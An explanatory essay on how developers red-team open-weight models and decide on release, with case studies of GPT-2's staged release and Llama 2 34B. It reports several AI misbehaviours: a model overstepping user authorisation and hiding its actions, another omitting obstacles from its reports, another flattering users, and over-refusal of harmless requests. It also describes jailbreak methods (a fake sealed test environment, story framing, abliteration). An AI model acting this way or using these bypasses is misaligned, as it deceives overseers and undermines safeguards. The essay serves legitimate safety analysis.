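# Red teaming and the decision to release or withhold open-weight model variants

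## What an open-weight release decision involves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies publish such models. Before they do, they normally run safety evaluations, which are structured tests for harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities. In one kind of safety evaluation, called red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model produce harmful output or reveal dangerous abilities. The developer then makes the release decision, which is whether to publish, delay, restrict or withhold the model.

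A developer usually has to decide about a family of models, which complicates the choice. The model its staff tested most carefully may not be the one it publishes.

### Weights, size and variants

A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The program converts text into numbers and combines them with the weights to predict the next piece of text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights has, for practical purposes, the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let customers take home, while others control every interaction customers have with it. Publishing the weights falls short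 of full open source, since most developers who do so keep their training data and training code private.

A model's size is its number of parameters, which developers often include in its name, so a 34B model has 34 billion. Larger models are generally more capable and need more expensive hardware. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the two models, released in August 2025, have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, and the smaller one took almost ten times less.

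The variants in a model family also differ in how far their training went. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has not been trained to refuse requests. Further training produces a chat model, which holds conversations and refuses harmful requests. Distillation produces more variants by training a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, which gives it some of the large model's abilities with relatively little compute. Whether the small model also learns to refuse harmful requests depends on which outputs it is trained on.

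A developer can also quantize a model, which means storing its parameters at lower numerical precision. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, gpt-oss-120b would fill about 218 gibibytes. OpenAI stored over 90% of the parameters at 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to 60.8 gibibytes and let the model run on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. OpenAI applied this compression during the later part of training, so the model it finished training and published was already compressed. Users also compress published models themselves, and the resulting parameters differ slightly from the ones the developer tested.

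These differences multiply, so four sizes, each released as a base model and a chat model at three levels of precision, make 24 variants. Even a single file can perform very differently depending on its settings. For example, gpt-oss-120b has three settings for how long it reasons before it answers. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 50.4% at the lowest setting and 92.5% at the highest, so a tester who used only the lowest would badly underrate it.

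Testing one variant's abilities reveals quite a lot about its sibling's. The smaller gpt-oss model scored below the larger on most of OpenAI's benchmarks, although it came out slightly ahead on one mathematics test when using tools and long reasoning. If the larger model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the smaller one probably isn't either. Refusal tests on one variant are a weaker guide to the other, because a smaller model can be worse at recognising a harmful request. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, on a set of requests about illicit and violent acts, though the two gpt-oss models together tended to do better than o4-mini on the test as a whole. OpenAI ran its refusal tests on both sizes, but it describes running its tests for dangerous capabilities on the 120b model. The smaller model's favourable result on dangerous capabilities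 is therefore an inferred rating, meaning one based on tests of another variant.

### Red teaming and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. To test refusals, OpenAI gave the gpt-oss models requests for content that its policies forbid, had another language model grade each answer, and reported the share of answers that were not unsafe. Other developers instead report the violation percentage, which is the share of prompts that draw an unsafe answer. These tests are easy to repeat, and their results can be compared across variants. But a benchmark can become too easy. OpenAI noted that its recent models score so close to the maximum on its older set of forbidden requests that the set is no longer useful, so it built a harder one from longer conversations that resemble real use.

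A red team chooses each attempt based on how the model responded to the last one. CBS News describes a week of such work by Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Mindgard's researcher first interfered with the model's standing instructions and persuaded it that it was running in a sealed test environment. The model then gave instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, but it still would not plan a bombing. Next, the jailbroken model wrote instructions for a second assistant that lacked even that limit. No list of prompts drawn up in advance would have included this last step, because it depended on the earlier ones working. The account is Mindgard's own, and Moonshot had not answered CBS News's request for comment.

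Programs can also red-team if they adapt their attacks to the model's answers, so the difference between the two methods is not simply whether people or machines do the testing. Some benchmarks also include attackers' techniques. In StrongReject, which OpenAI used, the tester inserts known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) into a fixed list of harmful requests. This usefully measures resistance to known jailbreaks, but not to new ones. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which combined fixed benchmarks with manual red teaming.

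Manual red teaming takes more expert time with each additional variant, while benchmarks mostly take computing time. When a model family is large and the publication date is close, red teaming is more likely than benchmarking to be unfinished.

### Why open weights change the decision

Users of a closed model send their text to the developer's servers, so the developer can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, and watch for abuse. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. These safeguards are not part of the model's weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can easily switch the filter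 off.

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it is included when they are released, but a user who can edit the weights can undo it. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of compliance, or use "abliteration", which locates the internal signal that accompanies refusing and removes it. CBS News found more than 8,000 models by searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That figure counts uploads, many of which may derive from the same few originals, and it doesn't measure harm, but it shows that removing refusals is routine. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the process onerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on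 ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

The third change is that nobody can take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers then found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. A developer can stop offering a model, and hosting sites can remove copies altered for harmful purposes, which makes the model harder to find, but existing copies keep working. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

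A developer that withholds a harmless model can publish it next month and lose only a month of use, but one that publishes a dangerous model cannot undo the mistake. Evidence that arrives after publication can only improve later models. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, infer that developers of open models should set the capability levels that trigger concern more conservatively than developers of closed ones, who have other safeguards to absorb some of the risk. OpenAI also concludes that testing should cover the ways a hostile user could feasibly modify the model. It applied this to gpt-oss, which it delayed for further safety tests.

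Delaying an open-weight release also delays its benefits. Open weights let researchers examine a model's internals, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. They can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails of advanced closed models misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They claimed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the opposite was at least as likely.

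Another consideration is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models and tools already available. If thousands of people have already downloaded an equally capable model, withholding another prevents little. The very largest models need so much hardware and skill to run and fine-tune that Tse and colleagues consider their misuse mainly a concern with well-resourced actors. The irreversibility of a release is a strong reason to finish the tests before publishing, but it doesn't show that a model that has passed them should stay closed.

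### From trained model to publication

In outline, the developer trains a model, tests it, reduces the problems that the tests reveal, tests again, gets approval, and publishes the weights. Most of the difficulty is in the first round of testing and in reducing the problems it reveals.

Developers of closed models can often fix a problem fastest by adding a filter on the server, but open-weight developers have to change the weights, and the changes that last tend to be those made earliest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Results vary, however. Casper and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering the data substantially reduced models' knowledge of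 biological hazards, and a third in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They add that a developer may discover that filtering has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

Every repair also changes the weights and so, strictly, produces a new variant. The earlier tests did not cover that variant, which is why there is a second round. A developer in a hurry may be tempted to rerun only the tests that failed the first time, but extra refusal training, for instance, can make a model turn down harmless requests, and repeating the original failed test would not detect this.

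Testing a model and approving its release are separate steps, and different people may perform them. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests on gpt-oss-120b and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber capability. Outside experts had already reviewed part of the method. A developer can also give auditors full access before release, or use a staged release, which widens access in steps as evidence comes in. With open weights, these stages have to come before the weights are available to download, because the developer can't control access afterward.

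### Three reasons for withholding

A developer may withhold a model variant because it has not done the red teaming. Meta gave this reason for withholding Llama 2 34B. Such a decision is not evidence of how dangerous the model is, because the tests might have gone well if they had been run.

A model may also have completed its tests and failed them. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model due in October 2026, because it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more prone to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that the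 successor was about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

A developer may withhold a model's weights for legal or commercial reasons that don't depend on safety testing, so a good test result would not change the decision. It may lack the right to publish the weights because of a licence or a dispute over training data, or it may prefer to sell access to a model that competitors could otherwise run and imitate for free.

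Outsiders usually rely on the developer to explain why it withheld a model's weights, and the developer has an interest in how the decision looks. Unfinished testing is easier to announce than a failed test, and it sounds more public-spirited than a plan to charge for access. A developer can also have several reasons at once, but each leads to different expectations. If only tests are missing, the developer should eventually report results and, if they are good, publish the same weights. If the model failed, the developer should publish a changed model or none. If years pass with neither tests nor weights, unfinished testing was at best an incomplete explanation.

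Four questions apply to every release. The first is which variant the developer tested, at which settings, and whether it tested the changes a hostile user would make. The second is what the developer inferred about the variants it didn't test. The third is who made the decision, and whether the people who ran the tests could have stopped the release. The fourth is which parts of the model and the evidence the developer published.

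## GPT-2, released one size at a time

Four years before Meta withheld Llama 2 34B, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 and then released them one at a time. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a news story coherently for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. It was a base model, so there were no refusals to test. OpenAI worried that its text might be good enough to deceive people, and the largest version wrote the best text.

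OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published the smallest of its four sizes. The largest followed on 5 November.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (124M) | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (355M) | Text samples from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million (774M) | The first version of a report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
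| November | 1.5 billion (1.5B) | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI's posts from the first half of the year give slightly lower counts, of 117, 345 and 762 million, for the three smaller models.

### Why OpenAI went by size

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) lists the misuse the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI did not claim to have seen any of this happen. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but hoped that withholding the larger models would initially limit how many organisations did so and give AI researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

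In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Larger models write coherent text more reliably, so size can serve as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for potential misuse. A developer that publishes a small model first can watch how people use it and decide about the next model based on the findings. Meanwhile, other researchers can work on countermeasures, and the public can learn to trust text a little less.

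In May OpenAI judged the 355M model riskier than the 124M one but much less risky than the 1.5B, and believed that many others could already train something similar. It had also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might publish an equivalent, how much demand there was for good uses, and what signs of misuse had appeared. It didn't say what level of any of these factors would stop a release. It also began sharing the two unreleased models privately with outside research groups that month.

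### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps, a government professor at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, the founder of the advocacy group Politiwatch, compared the three larger models. They gave each one the opening of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it generate the rest. In their first experiment, they kept only the best few of every 20 or so outputs, as a propagandist with some time might do. About 500 people took part for each model size. Readers judged the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for the 774M and 1.5B models, statistically similar to the real article's rating.

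In October Kreps and McCain ran a version of their study without human selection, because choosing the best outputs hides how often a model writes well. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a short program removed advertisements and unfinished endings. About 200 readers per model then each rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M and 6.91 for the 1.5B. The number of parameters roughly doubles at each step. The first doubling added 0.65 points and the second added 0.19, and the second gain was too small to be statistically significant with that many readers. The largest model did produce more stories with perfect scores, 19 out of 200 against 14 for the 774M. OpenAI said in November that the small average difference made it more inclined to publish the 1.5B model.

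Every story in the October experiment was generated from one sentence of one article, so the result may not hold for other subjects. A credible story may also do little harm. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that reading such stories barely changed people's views on policy. (Brundage worked at OpenAI, as the paper discloses.) In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain warned of another danger that their experiments did not measure: a flood of plausible text could make people stop paying attention to the news at all.

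### Detectors and the search for misuse

If a program could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, websites could filter it out. OpenAI's simplest detector used only the words and pairs of words in a text. On an even mix of human and machine text, it was 88% accurate for the 124M model and 74% accurate for the 1.5B model, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI later built a detector from RoBERTa, another language model, and this detector was about 95% accurate on the 1.5B model's text.

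In August OpenAI estimated that a working detection system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, because people write most of the text a website has to check. Suppose a machine wrote 100 out of 10,000 posts. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 posts that people wrote, so about five out of every six flags would be wrong. Fine-tuning also made detection less accurate. Accuracy dropped to 76% when OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and kept using the original model to detect the results.

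Detectors trained on a large model's text also worked well on smaller models' text, but those trained on a smaller model's text did not work as well on larger models' text. A detector built using only the published models would therefore have been poorly suited to the next, larger release. The samples OpenAI published in May helped because they let outsiders train detectors on the output of models they could not yet download.

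OpenAI's staff looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November the staff had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but nobody writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues accept that this monitoring could not reveal what states or sophisticated criminal groups were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

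Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of the outside groups with early access, tested whether extremists could use GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models mostly kept to the vocabulary and arguments of each ideology. So the lack of visible misuse was probably due more to how few people were trying than to the model's limits.

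### Critics and replicators

Some of the criticism concerned publicity. GPT-2 became known as "too dangerous to release", a phrase still in the headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) on the day the last model came out. OpenAI had been more hesitant in its announcement, saying that the decision was an experiment and might be wrong. OpenAI also noticed a drawback to the attention, as Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early forum talk about misuse to the press coverage.

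*How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that many AI researchers also resented the decision because they could not reproduce OpenAI's results without its code and training details. Others thought the danger was exaggerated. The Wikipedia article *GPT-2* quotes a critic who compared the model to Photoshop and argued that Photoshop had done society little harm, despite making images easy to fake, because everyone knew about it. On this view, people learn to doubt machine-written text by encountering it, so delaying release only delays that learning. OpenAI also wanted the public to become more sceptical, but thought people needed some warning first.

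The most practical challenge came in August, when two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5B model. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that they adapted the code of GROVER, other researchers' model for generating and detecting fake news, and trained their version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most of the datasets they tried. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reports that they wanted to show that such work did not require an elite laboratory. For more than two months, anyone could download a model equivalent to the one OpenAI was still withholding.

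Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how he solved undocumented hardware problems by trial and error. He had intended to publish his model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

OpenAI could fairly reply that it had predicted in February that others would replicate GPT-2, and had only ever hoped to buy time. In August it counted more than five groups that had replicated the model, and noted that some other developers were staging their own releases similarly. Leahy's decision suggests that persuasion could work, but the Brown students' release shows that one unpersuaded team was enough to make a replica public. Communication was also poor. The Brown team tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers and failed, and OpenAI had trouble finding out how far other replications had got.

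The two sides also disagreed about whether defenders needed the model. The Brown team argued that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best tool for detecting text that similar models generate. Solaiman and colleagues answered that it would help attackers too. They had also found that RoBERTa, which cannot easily generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Defenders needed samples of GPT-2's text more than the model itself, and OpenAI had already published samples.

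### Whether risk rose with size

Publishing small models first reduces risk only if small models are less dangerous, which seems true of the quality of their text. Readers found the 355M model's stories less credible than those of the two larger models, and detectors did worse as size increased. The trend continued after GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that people's ability to recognise machine-written news fell almost to chance as the models grew. The largest, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2. The small gap in credibility between the 774M and 1.5B models therefore did not mean that credibility had reached its limit.

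Model size was less informative about other risks. OpenAI tested for gender, racial and religious bias and found no statistically significant difference between the two largest models. A user's choice of settings could also affect detection more than model size did. When OpenAI restricted the 1.5B model to the 40 most likely words at each step, the simple detector's accuracy rose from 74% to 93%, a 19-point change, compared with a 14-point difference between the smallest and largest models without the restriction. Anyone who has downloaded a model can choose the settings that make its text hardest to detect.

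Comparing models from different families is harder than comparing sizes of the same model. Solaiman and colleagues thought GROVER's training data made it more reliable than GPT-2 at writing believable news, but that GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. Parameter count was a reasonable guide to text quality within GPT-2, whose four sizes shared the same training data, but not to what a model would do after someone fine-tuned it for a particular purpose.

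### Whether the evidence could have changed the next step

A waiting period has to be long enough for research, and the withheld model has to stay private until it ends. Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's report, later wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. She also describes how the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering it as a hosted service. OpenAI's nine months allowed much more research than 12 days would have, and its weights did not leak, although the Brown students' model made the absence of a leak less important.

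Much of the research did not depend on staged release. OpenAI's researchers tested the 1.5B model before its release, as did Kreps and McCain, so the case for publishing it did not rest only on results from smaller models. OpenAI needed to publish the smaller models first only to learn how the public would use them. Monitoring for misuse depended on this, but it provided the weakest evidence because it missed the most capable attackers. People who found the small models too poor to misuse might also have been waiting for a better one.

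Some evidence also arrived after the decision it might have informed. The methods *Appendix* (2020) to the study by Kreps and colleagues dates their earliest reader survey to July, about two months after OpenAI published the 355M model. The October experiment preceded the last release by less than three weeks.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 despite several findings that favoured caution. In August it announced the 774M model in the same post where it said that the reader studies had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. In November it published the 1.5B model while reporting that its best detector was not accurate enough to work alone and that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. These decisions may have been right, since OpenAI had also found many good uses and little sign of misuse. But OpenAI stated no threshold, so outsiders could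 not tell what result would have stopped a release. Stopping was at least possible, since OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774M model, might change its plan for the largest one.

The partners also had limited independence. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, they had to submit manuscripts for review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that researchers can report unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

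Each release also made the next one easier to justify. Once the 774M model was public, releasing the 1.5B model added only the difference in risk between the two, which the reader study found to be small. A developer could take many such steps, each adding little risk, and end up publishing a model it would have refused to publish at the start. By November, other developers had released larger language models than GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a "test case" of a complete staged release.

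## Llama 2 34B, withheld for lack of red teaming

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 as base and chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had also trained 34B base and chat models but withheld them because, it said, it had lacked the time to red-team the 34B sufficiently. Meta was not using size as a proxy for risk, since it published the larger 70B models the same day. OpenAI had used size that way with GPT-2, releasing the smallest model first and the larger ones later.

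*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes how Meta trained and tested the whole model family and gives results for the 34B alongside the others. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about the 34B, even though Meta never released it.

### How the chat models learned to refuse

Meta trained each base model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and chose not to filter toxic text out of this data. Touvron and colleagues wanted the base models to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and they worried that heavy filtering would accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. They warn developers to do significant safety training before deploying a base model.

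For the chat models, Meta did this training itself. It started with example answers written by annotators and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an annotator writes a prompt and chooses the better of two answers from the model. Meta trained reward models to predict these choices, then trained the chat model to write answers that the reward models score highly. It used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals can conflict. Detailed bomb-making instructions, for example, may help the person who asked but are unsafe. For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out unsafe behaviour and then picked the safer answer.

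Meta went through five versions of the chat models in this way. In each cycle, only the 70B model generated candidate answers, and the reward model selected the best. Meta then trained the 7B, 13B and 34B models on those selected answers, a form of distillation. The 34B chat model therefore learned much of its cautious behavior from a model that Meta released. But Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this distillation for later research, so they offer no evidence on how fully the 70B's safety training carried over to each smaller model.

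More safety training also made models refuse more harmless requests. In one experiment, Meta trained six versions of a model on the same helpfulness data but different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. The versions with more safety data handled hostile prompts much better, and their average helpfulness score stayed about the same. However, the version trained on all the safety data wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts and a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

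### What the red team did

More than 350 Meta employees, contract workers and staff of outside vendors took part in the red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and creative writing. They worked in small teams, each focused on one kind of risk or attack. Meta gave them definitions of the risks and only a few examples.

The risks included criminal planning, human trafficking, controlled substances, sexually explicit content, privacy violations and unqualified medical or financial advice. Testers presented their requests as hypothetical questions, misspelled them, or led up to them over a long conversation. They also tried prompts in other languages, although they were looking for harmful answers in English. After each conversation, the tester recorded the type of risk and rated its degree on a five-point scale. Meta also tested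 whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues say only that these findings were marginal and that Meta mitigated them.

Testers reported that early versions tended to give unsafe answers without flagging a problem, while slightly later ones would call a request inappropriate and then answer it anyway. Testers could reliably get around refusals by asking for a song or a story, or by wording the request in positive, empowering language. For several months, Meta analysed the conversations from each exercise, used some of them to train the next version, and then had testers attack that version.

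Touvron and colleagues describe only prompt-based attacks, so even a complete round of this red teaming would not have tested fine-tuning, one of the main ways to misuse an open-weight model.

### Measuring robustness

Meta measured the results of each exercise by γ (gamma), the average number of prompts per person per hour that made the model give a violating answer. Touvron and colleagues call γ robustness, although a lower value means a more robust model. Over several rounds, γ for the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the average time a tester needed to find a prompt that worked rose from about 33 minutes to about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

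This is a large improvement, but γ depends on the testers. Experienced testers may find weaknesses faster, while tired ones may run out of ideas and make the model look safer than it is. γ also counts mild and serious violations equally, and measuring it takes more hours of testing as violations become rarer.

A rate of 0.45 successful prompts per person per hour is also not low for a model that anyone can download. If 10,000 people with the testers' skill each spent an hour trying to misuse the 7B model, they would find about 4,500 prompts that worked. Meta's testers could make successful misuse slower, but not rare across a large population of users.

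Meta also found that, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises failed on the next version. This shows that Meta could fix the weaknesses its testers found, but it is weaker evidence about weaknesses they hadn't found, because Meta had trained the model on data from the same exercises.

Touvron and colleagues give γ only for the 7B model, as an example. They did not publish it for the 13B, 34B or 70B, so readers cannot tell whether the models Meta released had met a standard that the 34B had not.

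### Rating the answers to hostile prompts

Meta also had people rate each chat model's answers to a fixed set of 1,974 hostile prompts (1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations). The scale ran from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a severe safety violation, 2 a mild or moderate one, and 5 a safe and very helpful answer. Three people rated each answer, and Meta counted it towards the violation percentage if at least two of them gave it a 1 or a 2.

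The raters' average agreement score on the Llama 2 answers was 0.92 out of 1, so they applied Meta's rules consistently, though other people might prefer different rules. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the content standards probably favoured their own models, which Meta had trained to similar guidelines.

A low violation percentage can also come from being unhelpful. Falcon, an open-weight model from another developer, usually answered in a sentence or two, which left less room for unsafe content. Many of its answers were rated 3, meaning safe but unhelpful. Falcon did particularly well on single messages and much worse in long conversations. The other models, including Llama 2, also had more violations in conversations.

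Meta had people rate the 34B's answers, as it did for the three sizes it released, which took about 5,900 individual judgments per model. The 34B had therefore been tested with the fixed prompts and human ratings, but Meta said it had not been red teamed enough.

### The footnote and the 34B's results

In a footnote to the list of models it was publishing, Meta wrote that it was "delaying" the 34B because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". In the main text, it wrote that it had trained 34B variants and was reporting on them but not releasing them. The footnote implies a later release, which the main text leaves open.

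The 34B model did about as well as the other Llama 2 models on two automated safety benchmarks, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. ToxiGen's score is the percentage of outputs that an automated classifier judges to be toxic, so lower is better.

| Llama 2 size | Published in July 2023 | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, chat | ToxiGen, base | ToxiGen, chat |
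|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Yes | 33.29 | 57.04 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| 13B | Yes | 41.86 | 62.18 | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| 34B | No | 43.45 | 67.20 | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| 70B | Yes | 50.18 | 64.14 | 24.60 | 0.01 |

The 34B chat model was the most truthful of the four chat models. It also had the highest toxicity score of the four, but at 0.02% the score is negligible. The 34B base model was the least toxic of the four base models by a small margin. These figures would not lead a developer to withhold only the 34B.

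The human ratings are less favourable. Touvron and colleagues present the violation percentages in bar charts and describe those of the Llama 2 chat models as low at every size. But they single out the 34B, saying that its violation percentage looks similar to Falcon's. They say in the same sentence that Falcon's average rating was much lower, so the numbers they give in brackets, 3.88 and 4.45, are probably the average ratings of Falcon and the 34B on the five-point scale.

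The same passage places ChatGPT and Falcon behind the Llama 2 chat models as a group. If the 34B was about level with Falcon, it was probably the worst of the four Llama 2 sizes. Readers who discussed the paper online drew the same conclusion from the bar chart, and one described the 34B as far less safe than the other three. A small difference could be partly chance, since with 1,974 prompts a model with a true violation rate of 4% would typically score between about 3.1% and 4.9%. A gap of several percentage points would be too large to attribute to chance.

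If the readers were right, the 34B did worse than both a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The base models' toxicity scores do not follow size either. They rise from the 7B to the 13B, fall at the 34B and rise again at the 70B. Meta did not save time by inferring the 34B's rating from those of its neighbours. The violation percentages suggest that it was right not to, although a developer might reasonably expect a middle-sized model's behaviour to fall between that of the models on either side.

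### Lack of time

Meta's explanation is plausible. According to the model card, Meta trained the Llama 2 family between January and July 2023, and some of the data for the chat models dates from July. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, at most two and a half weeks after the newest data was collected. Red teaming cannot be completed until a model's final version exists, so if one size was ready later than the others, or needed another round of fixes, it could easily have missed the release date.

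Money was probably not the constraint. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a technical review that came out with the models, estimates that Meta spent millions of dollars on human preference data alone. But more money cannot always speed up testing when each round depends on fixes from the previous one.

The same review lists the 34B among the sizes that Meta was releasing. The reviewer had early access to the paper and may have read a draft written before Meta decided to withhold the 34B. But the reviewer may simply have missed the footnote in a paper of more than 70 pages, so the error is only weak evidence that Meta decided late.

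Meta was short of time only because it had chosen a release date, so the footnote describes a decision about priorities as much as a shortage. Meta could have postponed the whole family until the 34B was ready, or published the 34B a month later. Going ahead without the 34B was reasonable, because postponing everything would have kept three finished models from their users for the sake of a fourth.

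### A worse safety result

Meta may have withheld the 34B because of its higher violation percentage, though Touvron and colleagues do not say so. The percentage was also not alarming by the standards of July 2023, when people could already get unsafe answers from Falcon and from two other open-weight models, MPT and Vicuna, which had more violations than Falcon.

A bad safety result and a lack of time could both have kept the 34B from being released. If raters found that it gave more unsafe answers than the other Llama 2 models, Meta would have wanted to know why. The usual approach was to have the red team look for patterns, train the model on what they found, and test it again. With the release date close, there might not have been time for another round. Touvron and colleagues could then have truthfully written that the model needed more red teaming, without mentioning the bad result.

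This combination seems the most likely explanation because it accounts for why the shortage of time affected the 34B in particular. It is still an inference, since Meta never said that the ratings influenced its decision and might have withheld the 34B even if its ratings had been the best of the four.

### A difference in training

Some readers suspected that something had gone wrong when Meta trained the 34B. They pointed out that its benchmark scores seemed low for its size, that it did worse than the 13B at mathematics, and that Meta had trained it on different hardware.

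The 34B's mathematics score is lower than the 13B's because of an inconsistency in the table. Touvron and colleagues say that the score averages GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder benchmark. The 34B's score of 24.2 is that average, but the 13B's score of 28.7 is its GSM8K result alone. Its average would have been 16.3. On GSM8K, the 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B models scored 14.6, 28.7, 42.2 and 56.8, which puts the 34B about halfway between its neighbours.

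The other benchmarks are mixed. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across academic subjects, the 34B scored 62.6, a little more than halfway from the 13B's 54.8 to the 70B's 68.9. On programming and a set of standardised exams, it was only about a quarter of the way. The 34B's gains over Llama 1 also look slightly disappointing. Meta increased the training data for the two larger sizes by the same amount, from 1.4 trillion to 2 trillion tokens, but the 70B gained 6.6 points on the exams and 6.8 on programming over the old 65B, while the 34B gained only 1.7 and 1.8 over the old 33B. The 34B was still better than the old model on most tests, so if something went wrong in training, it did limited damage.

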